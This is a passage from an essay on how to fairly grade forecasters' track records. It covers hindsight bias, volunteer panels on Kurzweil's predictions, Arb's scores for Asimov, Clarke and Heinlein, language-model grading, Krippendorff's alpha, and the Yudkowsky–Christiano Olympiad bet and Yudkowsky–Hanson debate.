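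Garfinkel later considered dropping the example, although he was not sure that the more favourable reading was correct or that it would completely undermine his point. That was sensible, because a scorer needs to know which argument the author made before grading it. If the example stays in the record, it should count as a mistake on the first version and as unresolved on the second. Garfinkel had also noted that people seldom make coherence arguments any more, but this adds little, since an argument can fall out of use without being wrong.

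### Reasoning as evidence

Bensinger defended judging people by their reasoning. He pointed out that nobody can test claims about AGI with simple experiments on very similar existing systems. If readers ignored the quality of people's arguments and how well their views fit known facts, they would throw out most of the available evidence about whom to trust. He gave particular weight to retrodictions, cases where a view explains something people already know.

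He is right that readers should use this evidence when they decide what to believe, but including it in a track record risks counting it twice. A reader who finds an argument weak will already be less inclined to accept its conclusion, and may then trust it even less after marking the author down for the same weakness. A track record is most useful to people who cannot assess the arguments themselves, and a grade that depends on somebody else's assessment of those arguments gives them little independent help.

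Retrodictions also need caution, because explanations come easily once people know what they have to explain. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who knew the outcome offered more reasons for their answers than students who did not. A retrodiction is therefore worth much more if rival views have trouble accounting for the same fact.

The best solution is to report grades for justification separately from hits and misses, and to have people with opposing views assign them. Each grader should also state their own probability for the claim. Grades are more credible when these people still agree. For example, Bensinger defended his MIRI colleague Yudkowsky on most points, but he agreed with Garfinkel in criticizing a belief from 2001. Bensinger thought it was "very dumb" to have expected the institute's first untested idea to produce AGI.

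### Safeguards against hindsight

Since warnings do not work, scorers have to change the procedure. First, they should use only texts from the period. To judge how reasonable a claim was in 2008, raters should see what its author wrote then, the objections already in print and any forecasts others had published, but no later recollections. Knowing the outcome can also bias the choice of texts, since the students Fischhoff tested found different facts relevant depending on the outcome they had read. A fixed rule, such as taking everything the author published on the subject that year, is therefore safer than picking the passages that seem important.

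One group should also judge how likely the claim looked before another group decides whether it came true. Lehner and colleagues separated these tasks similarly when they inferred probabilities from documents. This order does not help much if the first group already knows the outcome, as everyone now does with chatbots. The method works best for obscure claims and for those that are still open. Raters can record now how likely today's predictions look, and others can resolve the predictions years later. For obscure claims, a scorer can also copy Fischhoff's design by telling only half the raters what happened, then publish the difference between the two halves' ratings as a measure of the panel's bias.

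Raters should write down the case for the opposite outcome before giving a probability. Fischhoff suggested that people absorb an outcome into everything else they know about an event and then struggle to imagine it ending differently. Habryka did something similar for Yudkowsky's forecast that AI might surpass humans by 2020. He thought the date would have been plausible if AI research had not gone through a long slump, chips had improved faster, and more talented people had entered the field.

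There is little evidence that this exercise reduces the bias, and it can easily turn into making excuses for misses. To score fairly, raters must spend as much effort on how the hits could have failed as on how the misses could have come true. For Hassabis's prediction that deep learning would master Go, that means explaining how the method might have stalled. The exercise should change only the estimate of how likely the outcome looked beforehand, so Yudkowsky's forecast for 2020 still counts as a miss, however plausible it once was.

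## Rating by panels and by language models

A single scorer who takes every precaution against hindsight can still be harsh, careless or fond of the forecaster, and readers have no way to tell. If several people grade the same claims, readers can see where the grades differ. Poor working conditions can still make a panel's verdict unreliable, and agreement among its members can be weaker evidence than it seems.

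### What to hide from raters

Blinding means hiding from raters something that could sway them. A scorer may want to hide four things:

- The author, because raters tend to forgive people they admire.
- The outcome, because it changes how likely a claim seems to have been. Somebody has to look up what happened, so this can apply only to people who interpret the wording or judge how confident or surprising it was.
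- The other raters' answers, because people drift towards an answer they can already see, and their agreement then proves little.
- The purpose, because raters who know that a study might embarrass a famous forecaster may want to help or hinder it.

The 2012 study by Lehner and colleagues came close to hiding all four, since its raters worked separately, using only a bare list of events. This is harder with futurists' predictions, because raters often need the surrounding text to understand a claim, and that text may reveal who wrote it.

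### Armstrong's panels on Kurzweil

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, checked Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Armstrong first graded ten of them, picked at random, and judged five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. One person's opinion seemed insufficient, so Armstrong asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered, and nine sent in grades.

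Armstrong had divided the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Each volunteer got the full list in a different random order, which kept the early chapters from getting most of the attention. Volunteers graded as many statements as they liked, choosing 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. They gave 531 ratings, about three per statement. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172, while the least active graded ten.

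The detailed version of *Assessing Kurzweil* contains the seven instructions that Armstrong gave the volunteers:

1. Judge the predictions as of 2011, and for the United States unless they name another place. This gave Kurzweil two extra years.
2. Count something as a prediction only if a person who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.
3. Decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999.
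4. Give no benefit of the doubt. "Two mighty towers will fall" does not predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, because nobody could have known beforehand what it meant.
5. Grade only the statement in question, using its neighbours as context.
6. Do not penalise triviality. "Computers will get faster" is true.
7. Follow the random order.

These are good rules, but three of them (2, 3 and 4) require raters to think as if it were still 1999, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people do this badly. The sixth rule keeps accuracy separate from difficulty, but it rewards padding. For example, Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one hit out of two for a passage whose only bold claim had failed.

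Meanwhile, Malo Bourgon organised a separate assessment on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good deeds. In 2020 Armstrong ran another panel, which graded 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Of the 46 volunteers with working email addresses, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement.

| Panel | Statements | Ratings | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
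|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 | 531 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia, 2013 | 171 | 204 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 | 3,078 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

In the 2020 panel, 52% of ratings were plainly "false" and 12% plainly "true". That panel's lower score is weak evidence about the raters, because they graded different predictions, made twice as far in advance.

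The gap between the two 2013 panels is harder to explain, since they graded almost the same statements. Youtopia's raters chose which statements to grade and entered their answers on a shared sheet, with another column for optional second opinions. They could therefore see each other's answers, while Armstrong's volunteers worked from separate lists. Youtopia's raters also did not get the instruction to ignore neighbouring statements, so they may have graded a true prediction lower because a false one was beside it. There was little more than one rating per statement, so a few strict raters could also have produced the whole gap.

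All three panels knew that they were grading Kurzweil's predictions, and why. Both 2013 results were far below the success rate Kurzweil had claimed. One reader suggested several reasons, including that the raters might not know about the latest products, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's own defence of a prediction to see how many changed their grade. This would be useful because raters who have never heard of a product will give the same grade as raters who know it but think too few people use it.

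### How closely the raters agreed

For each statement in the 2020 panel, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the grades, which measures how far they spread around their average. On the scale from 1 to 5, it is 0 if all raters give the same grade, about 1.4 if the grades are spread evenly across the scale, and 2 if half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5.

The average across the 105 statements was 0.97. The raters agreed perfectly on five statements. They called all five false, and most were about virtual reality or the illusion of another person's presence. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computers were so widespread that a student without one would rarely have a problem. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

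An average of 0.97 sounds like moderate agreement, but it is hard to interpret alone. If nearly every prediction is false, raters who answer "false" without reading will agree very well. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that raters agree no better than if somebody had shuffled their grades among the claims. Suppose three raters grade four claims as wrong (0), partly right (1) or right (2), and the scorer treats these as equally spaced:

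| Claim | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Squared differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

Each claim has three pairs of grades, which makes 12 pairs in all. Their squared differences add up to 4, so the observed disagreement is 4/12 ≈ 0.33.

To calculate the expected disagreement, the scorer pairs every grade with every other, regardless of which claim each grade is for. The table has five 2s, two 1s and five 0s, which form 66 pairs. Of these, 25 pair a 2 with a 0, for a squared difference of 4, and 20 pair grades that differ by one, for a squared difference of 1. The squared differences add up to 120, so their average is 120/66 ≈ 1.82. Alpha is then 1 − 0.33/1.82 ≈ 0.82, which indicates good agreement.

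Now suppose that claim A had received three 0s, and claim D two 0s and a 1. The raters disagree as often as before, so the observed disagreement is still 0.33. But 10 of the 12 grades are now 0, so the expected disagreement falls to 20/66 ≈ 0.30 and alpha drops to −0.10. The two 1s may be mistakes, and nothing in the grades shows that the raters can tell a better claim from a worse one.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of alpha for the 2020 panel. The panel's grades overall have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 2.13. The average variance within a statement must be at least 0.97², or 0.94, so alpha is at most about 1 − 0.94/2.13 ≈ 0.56. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. A single rater's grades for Kurzweil are therefore a rather poor guide to how someone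 else would grade the same statements.

Averaging several raters' scores makes them much more reliable. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), by the Spearman–Brown formula. With r at 0.56, averaging three raters raises reliability to 0.79, five to 0.86, and 29, the average number per statement in 2020, to 0.97. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If every rater overlooks the same product, the average will be wrong however closely they agree.

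Luu similarly saw no reason to trust the raters on either of Armstrong's panels. They came largely from LessWrong and similar communities, and Luu had often seen obviously wrong comments get the most votes on such forums. Luu also argued that adding up ratings across statements is meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement and rounded to the nearest point on the scale. By this method, only 3 of the 105 statements in the 2020 panel were true, or about 3% instead of 12%.

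The point about skipping matters for 2013, when most volunteers graded only part of the list. It matters much less for 2020, when leaving out the four people with gaps in their answers made no visible difference. The 12% is meaningful if readers take it as a share of ratings, not of predictions. Luu's averages also pull grades at both ends towards the middle, reducing plainly false predictions from 52% to 30% (32 of 105). If 80% of raters call a statement true and 20% call it weakly false, its average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". The median, the middle grade when all are put in order, would be "true" and is a better summary. Luu accepted that there is a case for using the median.

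### Arb's grades for three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky asked Arb for a simpler method than a large panel. In about eight weeks, Arb extracted the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and had contractors score them. A prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Arb also recorded how hard each prediction had been, and whether it concerned technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture. If a prediction had no date, Arb usually assigned it the author's average time horizon.

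Karnofsky calculated hit rates for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the claims with 1 point. Luu objected that a near miss is still a miss. The last column shows the harshest version of that view, which counts every such claim as wrong:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the middle group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
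| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Counting the excluded claims as wrong lowers the overall success rate from 44% to 37% but leaves the three writers in the same order. The effect is much larger for Asimov's predictions about what technology could do. His 73% rate excludes eight of 23 claims, and counting them as wrong lowers it to 48%. Neither rate is quite right, because Arb gave the same score to claims that were too vague to grade and claims that narrowly failed.

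Luu also thought Arb had been too generous. Some of the statements it scored as right, such as a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, were not predictions. Others were only claims that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend would continue.

Arb's published sheet of Clarke's predictions supports much of this. In 1960 Clarke wrote that "we may one day have machines" able to organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards". Arb labelled this "3D printing" and gave it full marks, although 3D printers do not build things from atoms and Clarke wrote only "may". Arb also gave full marks to a remark about the need to worry about the values of AI, while noting that it was "almost too vague to mean anything".

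The threshold for success also varies. In 1986 Clarke predicted that more and more robots would work in certain jobs by 2019, including fighting crime. Arb scored this as right, citing robot police dogs and a case in which police in Dallas killed a suspect with a robot. But it gave no points to Clarke's prediction that surgeons would operate on patients a world away, noting "Rare and dodgy". Clarke had added that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists, which may justify the stricter grade, but Arb does not explain the difference in its sheet.

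Some of Arb's errors counted against the authors. In a passage on how the body uses oxygen, Clarke compared unstable atoms to "crazed teenagers in stolen stratocruisers". Arb treated this and another mention of stratocruisers as a failed prediction of flying cars. It also marked Clarke wrong about "antideath hormone therapy" based on one sentence about a character's treatment. Karnofsky had said that Arb never used fiction as a source, but it evidently used imaginary scenes from a nonfiction book.

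The published sheet would not help anyone grade Clarke blind, since it shows each claim next to its source, its year and Arb's verdict. It also gives only one final score per claim, so nobody can calculate from it how far raters agreed. Luu did credit Arb with reviewing the raters' work and paying for corrections, which Armstrong had not done.

The person who collected Arb's data conceded on LessWrong that most of the entries were very far from forecasts that resolve cleanly. Karnofsky said he did not always agree with the scores and had linked to the full lists so that readers could judge for themselves. He wanted to know whether thoughtful people are hopeless at long-range prediction, for which it hardly matters whether the rate is 44% or 37%. The difference in method matters a great deal, however, when comparing these writers with people who make precise forecasts or with futurists whom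 Luu graded more strictly.

### Checking forecasts in official reports

Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, had earlier paid for a much more formal exercise. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes how analysts at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology graded forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. The analysts dropped one because it only repeated other people's forecasts.

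They began with a written dictionary for interpreting vague terms. Under its rules, they excluded forecasts that hinged on words like "perhaps". One researcher then looked for evidence of whether and when the event had happened, preferably from two independent sources, and a senior analyst checked the result. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of its time horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late.

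The analysts also recorded how much interpretation each verdict required. They needed none for 22% of the forecasts, a little for 37%, a moderate amount for 37% and a lot for 4%. Readers can use these ratings to see where the verdicts are least certain, which neither Armstrong's nor Arb's grades show directly. In one hard case, a 1964 report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the analysts assumed they had probably misunderstood the forecast.

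Of 769 forecasts, 761 were clear enough to assess, and the analysts could verify 435. Of those, 152 (35%) succeeded. Forecasts about population succeeded most often (41%) and those about the economy least often (18%). Forecasts that extrapolated trends did better than those that relied on expert opinion.

The success rate is uncertain because so many forecasts are unverified. It would be 20% if they all failed and 63% if they all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but events that never happened often leave little evidence, so the true rate may well be below 35%.

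The senior analyst reviewed a verdict that someone else had already reached. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but without two independent ratings it cannot show how often another researcher starting afresh would have decided differently. The researchers also knew which document each forecast came from. They judged 12 of 32 forecasts (38%) from Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* to be successes, while Albright's experts found roughly 45%. A difference of about this size is to be expected, since the two teams used different rules and different selections of forecasts.

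### The Hamilton study of pundits

People who argue about AI in public are more like television pundits than like writers of official reports. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* covers the American election season from September 2007 to December 2008. Donaldson, Doubleday and three other students at Hamilton College in New York State finished the study in 2011.

The students chose their subjects with unusual care from two lists: the 22 most widely read newspaper columnists and the 36 guests who had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday talk shows. Two names were on both lists, which left 56 people. The students drew from these at random, then reviewed up to 20 randomly chosen columns or appearances by each person. If someone had made fewer than five testable predictions, the students replaced that person with another chosen at random. These replacements made the study practical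 but excluded the most cautious commentators.

Each student used five-point scales to grade how confident a prediction sounded and whether the event took place. The confidence scale ran from "cannot happen" to "will happen", and students applied it using a dictionary of typical phrases. The final sample contained 472 predictions by 26 people, according to the executive summary of *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* The main finding, as summarised in Hamilton College's *pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, was that most of the 26 did no better than someone flipping a coin.

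The students also ranked the pundits by a score that combined how many predictions each had made with how many were right, wrong or hedged (*How Accurate Is Your Pundit?*, 2011). The economist Paul Krugman came first with 8.2. WHYY's *You can count on Ed, sorta* reports that nine people qualified as "good" predictors and that liberals did somewhat better than conservatives.

The ranking is much less reliable than the overall finding. With about 18 predictions per person, each hit rate has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The period also covers only one election, which the Democrats won, so anyone who routinely expected Democrats to do well would have scored well.

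Another weakness is that each student graded a different set of pundits, knew whom they were grading and already knew who had won. If one student was stricter than the others, that student's pundits would look worse even if their predictions were just as good. The dictionary of phrases limits this problem for the confidence grades, but the students still had to use their judgement to decide what had happened. It would have been better to mix all the predictions together and assign them to students at random, so that a strict grader affected all the pundits equally.

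### Grading by language models

These studies took a lot of work, and the main reason to use a language model is to reduce it. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) announced an attempt to automate Arb's method so that many more people's records could be checked. Spicer works at Sage, which builds forecasting tools.

Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a pilot that used a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded. A model first extracted the article's predictions about technology, then scored them from 0 to 2 on Arb's scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o was too erratic at extraction, finding anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was steadier, finding 12 to 17.

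In the run that Spicer reported, the model found 15 predictions where Arb had 14. Ten matched, and seven of those received the same score from both. The model missed four of Arb's predictions. Spicer suspected that it had left out two about birth rates as unrelated to technology, and had merged the other two, about a space station and a return to the Moon, with other claims about space. Deciding how much text counts as one prediction is evidently no easier for a model than for people.

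Agreement in seven out of ten cases is encouraging, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 93%. Spicer had also adjusted the prompt several times to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's. A fair test would have fixed the prompt first and then used a new article. Arb's scores had been public since 2022, before OpenAI released either model, so the models may have seen them in training. Matching Arb is also a doubtful goal where Arb was too generous, because the harsher scores might sometimes have been better.

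Both models are now far behind the best available, so the pilot probably understates how well a current model could find predictions and look up what happened. Better models do not solve the problem of blinding, though, and may make it worse. Their training data covers most of the internet, so it will often include who made a claim and how it turned out, while a human rater is less likely to know either if the claim is obscure.

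Even with the author's name removed, a model can recognise a famous sentence such as the one about "a brain in a box in a basement", and it has probably also read years of argument about whether Yudkowsky was right. Rewriting the sentence would disguise it better, but the grade may depend on the exact words. A scorer could tell the model to ignore what it knows, but that instruction failed with Fischhoff's students, and the scorer has no good reason to assume that it works better on a model.

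Scorers can measure how much a language model's grades depend on who made a claim. They can ask the model to name the author of each anonymous claim, and report its grades separately for the claims whose authors it identifies correctly. They can also submit the same claims under different names. If a prediction gets a better grade as Asimov's than as Heinlein's, the difference comes from reputation.

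Models have an advantage over people in rating recent claims, because their training data can predate the outcome. If a model whose training ended in 2024 is still available and has no access to the web, a scorer can ask it how likely a claim about 2026 looked, or what a vague phrase would have meant, without hindsight affecting the answer. People who test models as forecasters likewise ask only about events after the end of training. This method will not help with Kurzweil's predictions from 1999 unless somebody trains a capable model only on older text.

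Ten runs of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots, so they are not equivalent to a panel of ten raters, and a high alpha among them shows only that the model is consistent. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, but they were trained on much of the same text. For now, it seems best for people to make the final decisions and to use models to find candidate predictions, gather evidence and identify where human raters applied different thresholds to similar claims.

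### A protocol for a small panel

The following procedure suits a group that wants to grade one forecaster and has already listed the forecaster's claims by a fixed rule.

1. Draw 60 of the forecaster's claims at random, and add 30 by other people who wrote about the same subjects in the same years. The extra claims make it less obvious whose record is under review. They also show how harshly the panel grades in general. One reader of Armstrong's posts suggested a control of this kind, using the dated predictions that Joseph McMoneagle, who practised "remote viewing", had published a year before Kurzweil's book.

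2. Have two people who will not grade write a literal and a charitable version of each claim, before anyone looks up the outcomes. One should be sympathetic to the forecaster and the other sceptical. They should put a number on words such as "common" and add a deadline only if the text supports one.

3. Ask somebody else to collect dated evidence for and against each claim, with a language model's help if they like. Every rater should see the same evidence, so that grades do not depend on who happens to follow the technology.

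4. Test the rubric on 15 claims by a different author. If alpha is below 0.67, find the claims that caused the trouble, rewrite the rules and test them on 15 new ones.

5. Recruit ten raters in order to end up with at least five, since half of Armstrong's volunteers dropped out in 2013 and a quarter in 2020. Remove the names, shuffle the claims separately for each rater and keep the original wording with a paragraph of context. The raters should work alone and grade all 90 claims under both versions as true, near miss, false or cannot decide. At three minutes a claim, this takes each of them four and a half hours.

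6. When they have finished, ask the raters to guess who made each claim. Report the results with and without the claims they recognised.

7. Take the median grade for each claim, leaving out the answers of "cannot decide". If most raters chose that answer, list the claim as undecidable. Publish alpha along with the totals for both versions.

8. If a language model grades the claims too, fix its prompt beforehand and report its grades in a separate column.

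9. Send the forecaster the grades and the evidence and invite a reply. Let the raters read it and change their minds, then publish their grades from before and after.

10. Publish every claim, rating and piece of evidence, and pay for corrections. Offer the same reward for a prediction that the list should have included.

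## Comparison with what others expected at the time

Even a careful panel can only establish how many of a forecaster's claims came true. Being right half the time is a much better result for inventions that nobody else expected than for trends that were already in the newspapers. Karnofsky had no benchmark for telling a "fine" hit rate from a bad one, so he judged for himself how obvious the predictions had been. A scorer can make that judgement more systematic by rating the difficulty of each claim, or largely avoid it by comparing the forecaster with other people who considered the same question.

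### Arb's difficulty ratings

Arb's raters guessed how far each prediction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had departed from conventional wisdom. Their scale had five steps:

1. Already generally known
2. Expert consensus
3. Speculative but on trend
4. Above trend, or oddly detailed
5. Prescient, with no trend to go off

Karnofsky counted claims with a 4 or a 5 as difficult. Subtracting them from each writer's total shows how he did on the rest (the table leaves out ambiguous claims and near misses):

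| Author | Difficult claims: right / wrong | Hit rate | Other claims: right / wrong | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 / 11 | 48% | 13 / 18 | 42% |
| Clarke | 14 / 10 | 58% | 115 / 138 | 45% |
| Heinlein | 1 / 16 | 6% | 18 / 25 | 42% |

The three writers did about equally well on the easier claims. Heinlein's overall rate is low because only one in 17 of his difficult claims came true. Karnofsky's impression was that Heinlein made outlandish predictions about space travel and got others right by predicting that probably impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

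The ratings have a serious weakness, because Arb's raters guessed the difficulty of the predictions decades later, when they could see how things had turned out. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult claims than on the rest, which is odd if the scale measures difficulty. The numbers are small enough for this to be chance, but some individual ratings are hard to defend. Clarke's "antideath hormone therapy" got a 1, as if it were generally known, although no such treatment ever existed. His 1960 idea that a brain linked up by wire or radio could take part in any conceivable experience got a 2, as if experts had agreed on it. Arb also gave a 2 to Clarke's 1986 prediction that students would write their essays on computers and send them to their professors online. That rating may be right, but it could also result from hindsight.

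Arb revised its difficulty score for at least one claim, Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where the friends were, and do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. Arb first rated it difficult, then lowered it to a 3. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought it more impressive than any of Clarke's claims that kept a 4.

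Even with reliable ratings, a scorer would not know how many hits to expect. If informed people would have given Asimov's 21 difficult claims an average chance of 30%, about six should have come true, and the ten that did would be a very good result. If the average were 60%, 12 or 13 should have come true. The scale does not assign probabilities to its steps, so a scorer can only tell which case applies by finding out what other people expected.

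### Relative scores

A relative score is a forecaster's score minus that of a rival, or of the consensus, on the same question. With log scores in base 2, it takes a simple form:

Relative log score = log₂(forecaster's probability for the actual outcome / rival's probability for it)

A forecaster's relative score is +1 bit if they gave the outcome twice the rival's probability, and −1 bit if they gave it half. If both gave 10% to an event that then happened, both have a bad log score, but the relative score is zero because neither predicted it better. Scores from separate questions can be added. There is no need to rate difficulty separately, since both people faced the same question.

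### The Olympiad bet

The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, is one of the few cases in the AI debate where two leading figures gave numerical forecasts for the same event. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), a few months after the two had argued about it online. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold within the contestants' time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025.

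Yudkowsky first gave a probability of "at least 16%", against Christiano's 8%. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if the predicted event happened and lost him more if it didn't. After emailing him, Christiano decided to treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's description of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and with proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened. Yudkowsky's relative score could have come out in two ways:

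AI wins gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit

AI does not win gold: log₂(0.84/0.92) ≈ −0.13 bits

He therefore earned one bit, and would have lost about an eighth of a bit if AI had failed. The small penalty is fair because both men thought failure much more likely than success, so readers would have learned little from it about which of them understood the subject better.

One bit is a factor of two, so a reader who began by trusting the two men's views of AI equally would move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, in favor of Yudkowsky's. Christiano first proposed the same ratio, giving Yudkowsky twice his own weight after a gold medal and himself 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight otherwise. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the rule to a footnote. Doubling the weight makes sense only if the 16% and 8% forecasts were carefully derived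 from two complete theories, but both men had thought about the question for a few hours at most.

Their probabilities were also too close to show quickly who was the better forecaster. If they disagreed in this way about many separate events, and 16% was always the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits per question. Odds of 20 to 1 in his favour require 4.3 bits, so he would need about 87 questions. They had looked for other disagreements, including claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found none that would be settled cleanly in time.

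Yudkowsky's one-bit advantage also depends on which of Christiano's numbers a scorer uses. Earlier in the conversation, Christiano put the chance below 4%, which would have given Yudkowsky at least two bits. He raised it to 8% within the week, after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. In his comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market about the same event, Christiano said he would have gone to 10% if AI companies could have attempted the 2025 problems until the end of that year. Yudkowsky had at one point used wording that allowed this. Against 10%, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.68 bits. The 8% is the right figure to use because Christiano published it with a definition of the event more than three years before the outcome.

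The medal itself may also be weak evidence. Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. A slightly different set of problems could have produced a perfect score or no medal. Christiano's most confident prediction was that AI had only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for it, so their predictions on that problem can't be scored against each other.

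Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those changes are at least as large as the one he proposed in the weight given to Yudkowsky. They make sense even for somebody who gives Yudkowsky no credit, because the medal is evidence about AI regardless of who predicted it.

### The same forecast against other rivals

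Christiano was an unusually sceptical opponent. One commenter under his post believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would be on his side, but he was uneasy about the bet, and wished that Yudkowsky had been the one with the more contrarian view. Another reader gave 30%. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% soon after the market opened. These are the relative scores against each figure, in bits:

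| Comparison | Chance of gold | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | +1.00 | 0 |
| The other reader | 30% | −0.91 | −1.91 |
| Market after the trader's bet | 40% | −1.32 | −2.32 |
| Market before it | 58% | −1.86 | −2.86 |

Yudkowsky scores better than Christiano but worse than everyone else. The market prices are only partly reliable, because a single person moved them by 18 points and traders had little reason to correct them when their stakes would be tied up for years. The price was still only 45% not long before the 2025 contest, although Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reports that Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems from 2024. Even so, Yudkowsky's score is negative against any forecast above 16%, so the result shows that he did better than Christiano on this question, but not that he predicted better than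 informed people in general.

### The 2008 debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson gave few probabilities in their debate, so a scorer has to compare them without a formula that needs probabilities. For each disagreement, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* asks who would have been more surprised by later events, a reader who had believed Yudkowsky or one who had believed Hanson. "FOOM" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself until it far surpasses everything else. All the claims compared come from one collection of more than 700 pages, written between 2008 and 2013, which leaves less room for picking favourable quotations.

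The table lists the main disagreements from that comparison and the related discussions, with the evidence up to late 2026.

| Question | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | What followed | Better so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand | Almost no chance of success | A promising approach | Language models learned from ordinary text and left Cyc far behind | Yudkowsky |
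| AI or brain emulation (a scanned human brain running on a computer) | AI first | Emulation slightly more likely to be first | AI advanced enormously, while emulation remains distant | Yudkowsky |
| Arrival of human-level AI | Could not name the decade | Centuries, on one of his methods | Rapid progress across most intellectual tasks | Yudkowsky |
| Sharing knowledge and improvements between AI systems | Very hard | Easier as designs become standard | Most developers adopted one basic design, the transformer, and ideas spread quickly | Hanson, with some dispute |
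| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | A main source of progress | Companies spent vast sums on it, and abilities grew with it | Hanson |
| Number of insights needed | Perhaps ten, or even one or two | Many small ones | Mostly an accumulation of small improvements | Hanson, on most readings |
| Accumulated human knowledge | A good design can skip much of it | Essential | Language models start from human text, but also learn by trial and error | Unclear |
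| Who pulls ahead | A small team whose AI improves itself | The wider economy, improving together | Large companies lead, and AI does a growing share of their research, but none has suddenly overtaken the rest | Hanson, but unsettled |

Some of these predictions are easy to score. Hanson predicted that AI able to use Cyc would come well before AI able to use random human writing, and the reverse happened. Yudkowsky estimated that a roughly human-level mind could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but the estimate would have led his readers to expect AI to depend far less on hardware than it has. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning projects doubled about every six months.

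The judgment on sharing is less certain. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that developers reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks and can merge two related image models by averaging their internal numbers. A commenter awarded the point to Yudkowsky, replying that two language models still cannot exchange what they have learned except by training on each other's outputs, and that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Both descriptions are accurate. Hanson was right about standard designs and the spread of improvements, but Yudkowsky's narrower claim that one AI cannot directly transfer its knowledge to another has held up better.

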